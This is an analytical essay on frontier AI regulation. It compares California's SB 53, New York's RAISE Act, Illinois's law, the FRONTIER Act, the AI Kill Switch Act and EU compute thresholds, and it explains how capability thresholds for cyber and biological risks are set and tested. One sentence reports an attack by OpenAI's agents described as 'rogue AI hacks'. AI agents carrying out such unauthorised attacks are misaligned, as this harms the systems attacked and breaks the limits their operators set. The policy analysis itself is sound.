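Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread. If a company with a $20 million budget could build a model that helps people make biological weapons, a $1 billion threshold would miss it. They favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, because strict rules on who may possess or use such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination. They still think the largest developers would need rules of their own, because the most advanced systems would pose further risks. Their proposal is most convincing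 while only a few companies can build the most dangerous systems.

### Rules on hardware

A government can also regulate the chips and data centres used for AI. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that larger training runs have needed ever more chips and energy, both of which are scarce, so officials can trace those resources to the companies using them. Export controls on chips can even affect foreign developers, whom domestic safety laws don't reach.

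Chip rules burden chipmakers, data-centre operators and their customers, including customers with harmless projects. They also miss small models that need little hardware, and they don't require anyone to test or secure a model.

A rule on chip sales may fail because developers can rent chips instead of buying them. Lau and colleagues report that Chinese developers had been renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, and that the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to address this loophole. Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

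### The scope tests in three state laws

California, New York and Illinois combine a model test with a developer test. The model test determines whether the law applies to a company, and the developer test determines how many duties the company has.

The California code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, defines a foundation model as one with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) count towards the total, so a model can pass this threshold after its original training run. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates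 are companies under common control, so a developer can't get below the revenue threshold by moving revenue to a sister company.

New York and Illinois use essentially the same tests. The law firm DWT says in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all of them.

The $500 million test separates basic duties from heavier ones. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety plan, summarise their risk assessments, and regularly tell the state about catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Of the three states, only Illinois requires large developers to have a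 yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The test counts revenue from any source, so a supermarket chain with $10 billion in sales would become a large frontier developer as soon as it began training a big enough model. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no customers would have only the basic duties. Revenue is a reasonable guide to who can afford an audit, but a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is.

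Even a large developer's duties mostly concern its frontier models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a safety plan for those models and encourages, but doesn't require, reports of incidents involving smaller ones. The team of ten smaller models described above would therefore fall outside the plan, even if a large developer built it.

### What New York dropped

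New York's original RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, had different tests. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a frontier model had to both exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The law also covered models made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation, or training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) adds that the developer had to spend at least $5 million on the distillation. A developer counted as large if it had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models.

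Hochul signed the law on condition that legislators would amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 adopted California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. That definition has no cost floor or clause on distillation, so New York's law lost both. New York seems to have dropped them mainly to match California, not because it found that distilled models are safe.

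Removing the cost floor makes the law broader over time. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $150 million today and half as much in a few years. A new model of that size would then cost $75 million, so the original law would not cover it. The amended law would still treat it as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations.

New York's law no longer covers a distilled model unless the model's own training passes 10^26 operations. This makes the law narrower, and it may matter more. Maldonado notes that a distilled model keeps much of the larger model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost.

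The new revenue test also leaves fewer developers with the heaviest duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A laboratory that had spent $200 million on compute and sold nothing would have been a large developer under the original law but isn't one now.

### The federal proposals

Congress has several competing proposals, which combine the same ingredients differently. The table compares them with the state laws.

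| Rule | Model or system test | Financial test | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Same | Same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Same | Same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; safety plans and audits start in 2028 |
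| FRONTIER Act | Same | Two higher tiers, each with a revenue test and a spending test | House bill; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million of compute | At least $500 million a year from the technology | House bill, in committee |
| Anthropic's proposal | "Very large" models | More than $500 million a year from AI, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research | Private draft, as of November |

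The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts a developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, again including affiliates. A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. For a very large one, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. The $50 million threshold averages about $17 million a year, so a laboratory could pass it soon after it started selling.

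Under the bill, all frontier developers would publish transparency reports and report incidents. Large developers would also need safety plans, registration and yearly audits, and very large ones would need continuing assessment by a licensed outside body as well. Representative Scott Franklin, who backs the bill, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill recognises "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

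The bill has a weakness if powerful models become cheap to build. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but couldn't lower them, so Congress would have to pass a new law to cover smaller developers.

The bill would also override state laws on frontier models while leaving state rules on uses in place, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, its Democratic sponsor. Trahan published a new outline on 19 November that would let states keep stricter laws on frontier models, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed. Lau and colleagues write that Trahan may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author.

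The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to companies that operate a system and offer it to others. Developing the system must have taken more than $100 million worth of compute at American cloud prices, and the company must have earned at least $500 million in revenue from that technology alone in the previous year.

The bill can also cover a company that never trained a model. A firm that earned $600 million from a coding assistant built on another company's frontier model would apparently qualify. Representative Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, says it wouldn't affect open-weight models as written, according to his office. The Homeland Security Department would update the definitions every year, which would help them keep up with the technology but make it harder for companies to plan. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the current session ends in early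 January.

Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the draft builds on a framework the company published in June. The framework covers developers that train very large models and pass either a revenue or spending test.

### Which rules cover which organisations

Take four imaginary organisations that do business in all three states and in the EU:

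- A rich laboratory trained its model with 3 × 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of $400 million. It earns $20 billion a year by selling access to the model and has spent $30 billion on AI in three years.
- A laboratory without revenue trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of $250 million. Investors have given it $1.5 billion a year for three years, all of which it spent on AI research. It has not released the model.
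- A small firm with $5 million in revenue spent $100,000 fine-tuning an open-weight model to rank job applicants.
- A bank with $10 billion in revenue buys AI software to score loan applications.

| Rule | Rich laboratory | Laboratory without revenue | Fine-tuning firm | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Yes, all duties | Basic duties only | Probably not | No |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Yes, top tier | Bottom tier only | Probably not | No |
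| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's June framework | Yes | Yes, because of its spending | No | No |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Only for products with a listed use | No | Yes, as provider | Yes, as user |

The fine-tuning firm is the least certain case. If the open-weight model took more than 10^26 operations to train, someone might argue that the firm has trained a frontier model. California's definition of a frontier developer makes that reading unlikely, because the developer itself must have used, or intend to use, that much compute. The Illinois wording is less explicit on this point. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether New York's law covers them.

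The bank is an easier case. DWT explains that New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use, license or host other people's models, or build applications on them. Even if the bank offered its customers a chatbot, the AI Kill Switch Act would apply only if the bank earned $500 million from it.

The laboratory without revenue shows how a revenue test can fail. Its model has passed the same compute threshold as the rich laboratory's and may be just as capable. But under the state laws it needs no safety plan or audit and doesn't have to tell anyone about catastrophic risks from internal use. Its transparency report is due only when it releases the model. Until then, it mainly has to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements.

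The FRONTIER Act would treat the laboratory in much the same way. The laboratory's $4.5 billion of spending is more than four times what the large tier requires, but the tier also has a revenue test, which the laboratory fails. The government could still issue an emergency order against the laboratory, because that power extends to every frontier developer.

Anthropic's framework covers the laboratory because a developer has to meet only one of its two tests. Replacing "and" with "or" in the FRONTIER Act would cover too many developers, since any frontier developer with $50 million in revenue over three years would then count as large, however little it spent on AI. It would be better to count a frontier developer as large if its AI spending is high, whatever its revenue.

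The EU's high-risk rules cover the fine-tuning firm and the bank, which the frontier rules largely leave alone, but they don't cover the unreleased model. A government worried about both unfair hiring and catastrophic risk therefore needs a separate trigger for each. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a possible intermediate step for the frontier rules, in which a model test decides which developers the law covers and the duties then apply to all those developers' risky activities. California, New York and Illinois already have the model test, so they could move in this direction by extending a large developer's safety plan to its smaller models and to the systems it builds from them.

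## Using training compute as a first filter

California, New York, Illinois and the EU all use training compute to identify models that deserve extra attention. Developers can estimate it before training starts, long before anyone can test what the model can do. But legislators care about how dangerous a model is, and training compute was never an exact measure of that. The link between compute and danger has weakened since they set their thresholds.

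### Counting the operations

For language models, engineers commonly estimate training compute with a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters after comparing the prediction with the right answer.

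| Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 49 billion, out of 1 trillion in total | 34 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | Right at the line | No |

The second row has the dimensions of the largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, from 2024. The model in the last row is a mixture of experts, which has many parts but uses only a few for each token. The formula excludes idle parameters because they do no arithmetic. Using the full trillion by mistake would give 2 × 10^26, about twenty times too much.

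A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which at full speed does 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Real training runs use chips at less than full speed. At 40% of full speed, a developer would need about 13,000 A100s for ten weeks to reach 10^25 operations. If each chip cost $2 an hour, the bill would be around $45 million, though newer chips do the same work for less.

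*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's research service, suggests comparing the results of the two methods to verify what developers declare. If a developer's stated parameters and tokens imply 6 × 10^24 operations but its chip records imply 2 × 10^25, a regulator has reason to ask about the difference. The study also suggests protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters, because the comparison can't detect a training run that nobody declared.

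Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure training compute, but they don't think the details matter much, because the largest training runs have been growing about fourfold every year. That reasoning works for a regulator who wants to find the leading developers. It is less helpful to a company whose estimate is 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, since a different method could put it over a threshold of 10^25.

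### The lines at 10^25 and 10^26

President Biden's executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023, and EU negotiators settled on 10^25 that December. The largest model that year was Google's Gemini Ultra, trained with about 5 × 10^25 operations, according to the database figures in Kumar and Manning (2025), *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. The EU threshold therefore covered that year's strongest models, while the American one was about twice what the largest had used and was meant for the next generation.

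Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. It can then try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk. A developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 operations on poor data and got a mediocre model might succeed.

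The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what it must consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, so a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations and with 40,000 such users would be an obvious candidate for designation.

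The American state laws are more rigid. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how capable or harmless it turns out to be. This makes the laws easier to apply, but officials cannot reclassify a model that the threshold puts in the wrong category.

### Which training counts

Developers now train models in stages. Pre-training on a huge body of text comes first and has traditionally used most of the compute. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then make the model more useful. California counts the compute from these later stages too, so a model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and 1.5 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would reach 1.05 × 10^26 and qualify as a frontier model.

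Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts all compute meant to improve the model before deployment, explicitly including compute used to generate synthetic data (training text produced by another model).

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should count only the compute used in pre-training. Research linking compute to performance dealt with pre-training, they said, and other companies often fine-tune the same model many times, so someone would have to keep remeasuring its compute. They also thought later training used too little compute to matter. It usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of among ordinary language models.

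A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting all computation that directly changes the finished model's parameters, with specific exceptions. They explain that developers have blurred the boundary between pre-training and later training, so a rule that counts only pre-training could miss much of what makes a model capable. Their rule is probably the better one now, although it requires more record-keeping.

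Even a count of every operation can miss large gains from improvements made after pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite research in which such improvements had the same effect as multiplying training compute by five to twenty. If an improvement uses 1% more compute but has the effect of 500% more, adding the 1% to the total is accurate but gives a regulator almost no information about the gain.

### The case for compute as a filter

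Heim and Koessler's argument for using compute begins with scaling laws, the observed relationships between training compute and a model's prediction errors. More compute tends to mean fewer errors, and fewer errors tend to mean greater ability. Greater ability can increase risk, because a model that is better at programming is also better at hacking, and because people rely more heavily on a more capable model. Heim and Koessler accept that each step is looser than the one before, and they call compute a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk.

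Supporters of training compute defend it because a first filter has to work early and be easy to apply. A direct estimate of risk or a test of the model's abilities would be more relevant, but nobody can test a model before it exists. A count of users is available only after release. Compute can be estimated in advance, and the company that rents out the chips can help to confirm the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Compute also rises with the cost of development, so most small developers fall below the threshold. A developer who uses less compute to avoid the rule will normally end up with a weaker model, other things being equal.

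Their argument depends just as much on what happens to a model above the line. They want the developer to be required to notify the government and examine the model for dangers. The results should then decide which safeguards the model needs. A government may require precautions before the results are in, as long as it can lift them if they prove unnecessary. In their view, most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute at all.

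Suppose a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations catches a model that has no dangerous capabilities. If crossing the threshold triggers only a notice and some tests, the developer loses a few weeks of work, whereas a ban on release would keep a harmless product off the market. A measure as rough as compute is therefore tolerable as a first filter but much harder to defend as the basis for a final decision.

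The 2023 executive order stayed close to this approach, since it mainly asked developers for information about their training, security and test results. The EU AI Act goes further by also requiring providers of models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations to reduce systemic risks and secure the model, although it leaves room for judgement about how. The chance to rebut the presumption therefore matters more than it would under a pure reporting rule.

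### Hooker's objection and the record since

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her view that the relationship between compute and risk isn't stable, and that more compute doesn't always bring more risk. Much also depends on how people use a model after training, which a training total leaves out. If she is right, a fixed threshold will catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones, and both errors will become more common over time.

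Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker overlooked a threshold's limited purpose. The two sides disagree partly because they have different rules in mind. Hooker's criticism seriously undermines a law that treats every model below the threshold as safe, but it is weaker against a law that uses the threshold to decide where officials should look first and allows them to look elsewhere too.

Events since 2024 have mostly supported her prediction that the relationship would change. A year later, Erben and colleagues found that the correlation between pre-training compute and ability had weakened, and said they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier. The EU's compute threshold has also become outdated quickly. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass it in the following months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold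 a looming test*).

But Heim and Koessler's practical point has also held up. After describing all these problems, Erben and colleagues still considered compute the best measure available before deployment. Ansari is much more critical but wants to keep it as a preliminary screen. Neither found another number that a regulator can check before a model exists.

The compute line isn't to blame for every gap in a frontier law. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's law had not covered the attack by OpenAI's agents. The law's narrow definition of an incident is a more likely reason than its compute line, and a lower line wouldn't have changed that definition.

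### Why the link to ability has weakened

The most familiar cause is better algorithms, as researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. If the compute needed for a dangerous skill halved every year, a skill that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026 and about 6 × 10^24 in 2027. A model trained with the 2027 amount would fall below both the American and European thresholds, whereas one trained with the 2023 amount would have at least roughly reached both.

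Some researchers therefore propose measuring effective compute, which adjusts the raw total for progress in algorithms. If this year's methods are four times as efficient as those of a reference year, 3 × 10^25 operations today would count as 1.2 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler agree that effective compute would track risk better, but it is much harder to measure. Somebody would have to decide how efficient a secret training method is, and its efficiency could differ between mathematics and biology.

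Distillation makes it unclear which compute to count. A large model might take 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and a small one might take 5 × 10^24 to learn from its answers. A regulator could count only the small model's own training, or add the compute that the large model used to write those answers. Producing a token takes two operations per active parameter. If the large model has 200 billion active parameters and wrote a trillion tokens, the second method adds about 4 × 10^23 operations, which raises the small model's total by only about 8%.

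Adding all of the large model's training compute would bring the total to more than 2 × 10^26, but then even a tiny distilled model that only summarises emails would count as a frontier model. None of the three totals measures how much ability has passed from the large model to the small one, which can only be established by testing the small model.

The newest difficulty comes from inference compute, the operations a model uses when it answers. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, work through a problem at length before they reply, and they often do better when they have more time. Take a model with 100 billion active parameters:

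- A short answer of 500 tokens takes about 10^14 operations.
- An answer after 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10^16.
- A hundred such attempts, from which the user keeps the best, take about 10^18.

The training total is the same in all three cases, but the model may solve problems in the last one that it could not solve in the first. A regulator can no longer judge a model's ability from its training alone, because that ability depends partly on how much a customer is willing to spend on an answer. Software that lets a model use tools, remember earlier work and break up long tasks can also increase its ability without adding to the training total.

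Ansari points out that neither the EU's threshold nor the 2023 executive order attached any duty to inference compute. A second threshold for inference would be awkward because a training run is one large project by one developer, whereas a popular model answers enormous numbers of small requests, most of them harmless. Checking individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy, unlike checking a training run.

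He looks instead at twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict what models do once they are in use. By his rating, the technology needed for fifteen of them is already in commercial use by a major provider, though this only means that the components exist. He rates none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own models, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the controls built into it. Such measures could supplement a training-compute threshold for models that companies offer over the internet, but they would help much less with open-weight models on private computers.

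### How many models each line catches

In April 2025, estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, suggested that about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 operations and two had passed 10^26. In a forecast written that month, Kumar and Manning predicted how those numbers would grow.

| Line | April 2025 | End of 2028, middle estimate | End of 2028, 90% range |
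|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Kumar and Manning first projected the world's total computing power for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold each year. They assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divided the training compute between large and small models roughly as developers had from 2017 to 2023.

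The last assumption is the most worrying, given how much training has changed since 2023. The database also leaves out many less prominent models, so the middle estimates are probably too low. But the EU would not regulate all of these models. Some will be available only in China, for example, and the Act may not treat image generators as general-purpose models. The figures are for models, not companies, and one large developer may account for a dozen of them.

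Even so, the table shows that raising the threshold once would achieve little. A tenfold increase would only halve the number of models above the threshold in 2028. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of four or five each year, it will increase tenfold in about a year and a half.

Kumar and Manning also examined a relative threshold, which covers every model trained with compute within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their middle estimate stays at 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. That number fits the advice of Erben and colleagues, who want regulators to use compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than track a particular level of ability.

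### Keeping a line up to date

A fixed compute threshold gives companies the most certainty. A developer planning a training run for next year knows whether the law will apply, and lawyers will seldom disagree about it. But the threshold will have to change eventually, and it isn't obvious in which direction. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a given danger becomes possible with less compute, but also a reason to raise it, because more small developers can then afford models above it. The threshold may also need to rise if experience shows that models of a certain size are fairly safe, or fall if criminals become more skilled at using them.

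A relative line keeps the workload steady without new legislation, but it makes a model's status depend on what other developers do. Suppose the line is set at a tenth of the largest training run so far. If that run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the line is at 5 × 10^25, and a model trained with 10^26 is above it. If a competitor then trains a model with 5 × 10^27, the line rises to 5 × 10^26 and the first model falls below it, even though it is no safer than before. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its owner may want to keep secret. A relative line is therefore a good way to find the frontier, but it is poorly suited to a danger that stays the same as the frontier advances.

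A benchmark of ability would solve that problem by catching an efficient small model and exempting a wasteful large one. Article 51 already permits benchmarks alongside compute. But a model can't be tested before it is trained, and the result depends on who does the testing and how hard they try. A benchmark makes more sense as the next test for models above the compute threshold, or as grounds for designating a model below it.

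The remaining option is to let a regulator amend the number, as the EU has done. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do so through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or national governments can block. This is faster than amending the Act itself, but it works only if the Commission is willing to use the power.

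The Commission seems not to have updated the compute threshold so far. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that it hadn't committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments had called for an update. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the amendments that took effect in July left the duties for general-purpose models in place. In September, Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations.

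The delay has made the EU's presumption increasingly odd. The law targets models that match the most advanced ones, a standard that rises every year, yet it presumes that a model meets this standard if its training compute exceeds a threshold from 2023. As the gap grows, more providers will have good grounds for rebuttal, and the Commission will have to review their arguments. Raising the threshold would help, but it would also miss more small models with unusual abilities unless the Commission used its power to designate them.

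California may be moving away from a single compute test. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow. If legislators applied those standards to literally every AI company, the 10^26 compute threshold would no longer determine who has to meet them, though it could still determine who has heavier duties.

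### Sacks's objection to a line at 10^25

In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made the same argument against a draft bill by Anthropic that would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. He warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

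He returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that small firms would find the costs harder to absorb than large ones, which could protect established companies from competition. The article puts the training compute of the leading models at around 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Developers rarely publish their totals, so that figure is a rough estimate.

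Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier, and Kumar and Manning's forecast supports his word "eventually". But if the leading models are at 10^27, a relative threshold set at a tenth of their compute would be 10^26, which the three state laws already use. His evidence is a reason to raise the threshold and doesn't count against having one.

The effect on start-ups also depends on what else the bill requires. If the draft keeps the revenue and spending tests from Anthropic's June framework, a start-up with a model at 2 × 10^25 would normally be exempt. The draft also seems to reserve its harshest measure for a much smaller group. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes what is apparently the same document, which would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious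 injuries. Developers would then face closer scrutiny based on compute, but would have to stop only after a separate judgement about harm.

The cost of a low compute threshold depends heavily on what it requires of developers. If they had to file a notice for each of the 165 models in Kumar and Manning's middle estimate for 2028, and each notice cost $50,000 to prepare, the total would be about $8 million. If each model needed a $5 million audit, the total would be $825 million, and Sacks's complaint about small developers would be hard to answer. Congress could keep the 10^25 threshold for the notice and require audits only for models that are closer to the frontier or do badly in tests.

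## Setting capability thresholds and testing against them

Regulators can use training compute to choose which models to examine first, but it doesn't show which models are dangerous. Developers and legislators use capability thresholds to identify the dangerous ones. A capability threshold is a stated ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help, that triggers further safeguards or restrictions once a model has it.

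The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* explains why capability thresholds are the most common kind in developers' safety policies. A capability is more closely related to harm than an amount of compute is, and evaluators can already test for it. A risk threshold would limit the probability and size of the harm itself, but those are harder to estimate. One weakness the Forum points out is that capability tests leave out the circumstances in which people will use the system. A model that finds software flaws is more dangerous if hospitals take a year to repair them than if they take a week, but its test score is the same in both cases.

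Developers have written almost all the existing thresholds themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies, nine of which include capability thresholds. The most common subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it defines and assesses its thresholds, but lets the developer choose them. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is somewhat stricter. Signatories must define tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, make the tiers measurable, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached.

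### A threshold for cyberattacks, step by step

Suppose a government wants a threshold for AI-assisted attacks on hospitals. The figures below are invented, but developers' policies broadly follow the same steps.

Officials begin with a threat scenario in which a criminal gang shuts down the computers of fifty hospitals at once and demands a ransom. It must be detailed enough for experts to list what the gang would need to do, such as getting into the networks, spreading unnoticed, disabling the systems and collecting the money.

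Then they look for the step where AI would add the most risk. Gangs can already write convincing emails and collect ransoms, so a model that helps with those tasks adds little. But suppose only 30 gangs employ people who can find zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't know about) and turn them into working attacks. If a model could do that work, another 3,000 gangs might be able to attack well-defended hospitals. The shortage of these experts has kept the number of attacks down, so the threshold should cover a model's ability to do their work.

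Officials might describe that ability as finding unknown flaws in well-defended systems and building working attacks on them without human guidance. Describing what the model can do is better than naming a score on a particular test, because the test will eventually need replacing.

They choose a test only after that. Evaluators could collect 40 flaws that came to light after the model's training ended, give the model the unrepaired software in a sealed environment, and count how many flaws it finds and exploits. They should set the pass mark beforehand, say 20 out of 40. They also have to decide how many attempts and how much computing time to allow, since a real gang could buy plenty of both. Experts could then check the result by having the model attack systems with no known flaws.

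Safeguards take time to build, so the government also needs an earlier warning level. If the best models' score rises by 4 flaws a month and safeguards take three months to prepare, the score will rise by 12 in the meantime. If evaluators run the test once a month, the score could rise by another 4 before anyone notices. The warning level should be no higher than 20 − 12 − 4, or 4 out of 40. A developer would have to start work while its model was still failing nine tasks out of ten, because a higher warning level could leave too little time to finish the safeguards.

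The last step is to decide the response in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a pair of conditions: if a measure of risk reaches its threshold, a measure of the safeguards must reach its own threshold too. At the warning level, the developer might have to inform the government. At the threshold, it might have to keep the model off the market until at least 99% of jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions) fail in testing. If officials wait for the test results before deciding the response, they will have to negotiate it with a company that has a finished product and customers waiting for it.

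### Where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind draw the line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, while a Critical capability could open up new ones. A model with a High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with a Critical capability also needs them during development because it might do damage before any customer has used it.

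Anthropic and Google DeepMind have thresholds for similar dangers, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The table compares the three companies' lower thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, as quoted in *Common Elements*. Anthropic has since replaced the version quoted here.

| Company and threshold | Who gets the help | How much help counts |
|---|---|---|
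| OpenAI, High | Anyone with basic relevant training | "Meaningful" help in creating a known threat |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Enough to "significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Groups with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

Both OpenAI and Anthropic also had a higher threshold. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. Anthropic's covered a model that could substantially help the weapons programme of a state with moderate resources.

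None of these thresholds includes a number. Suppose evaluators give one group of novices a model and another group only a search engine, and 8% of the first group complete a laboratory exercise compared with 5% of the second. One evaluator could call the difference of three percentage points small, while another could call the 60% higher success rate large. "Meaningful uplift", the usual phrase for help that counts, allows both readings. A company could remove the ambiguity by stating in advance what increase it considers meaningful, such as a doubling of the success rate.

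The measured increase in risk depends on the baseline. OpenAI's lower threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind's uses a world without generative AI. Suppose 2% of novices succeed with the tools of 2021, 10% with models already on sale, and 11% with a new model. The new model makes success 5.5 times as likely as the 2021 tools did, but only 1.1 times as likely as its competitors do. If every developer compared its new models only with those already on sale, each could release a slightly more dangerous model than the last and report almost no added risk. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

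OpenAI's cyber thresholds are more concrete. *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines a High model as one that can develop working zero-day attacks to use remotely against well-defended systems, or that can meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions with real-world effects. A Critical model can develop such attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Critical therefore differs from High mainly in breadth and independence. Anthropic's policy also covered cyber operations and autonomous AI research. Google DeepMind also has levels for cyber and machine learning research, which it derives by identifying the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm.

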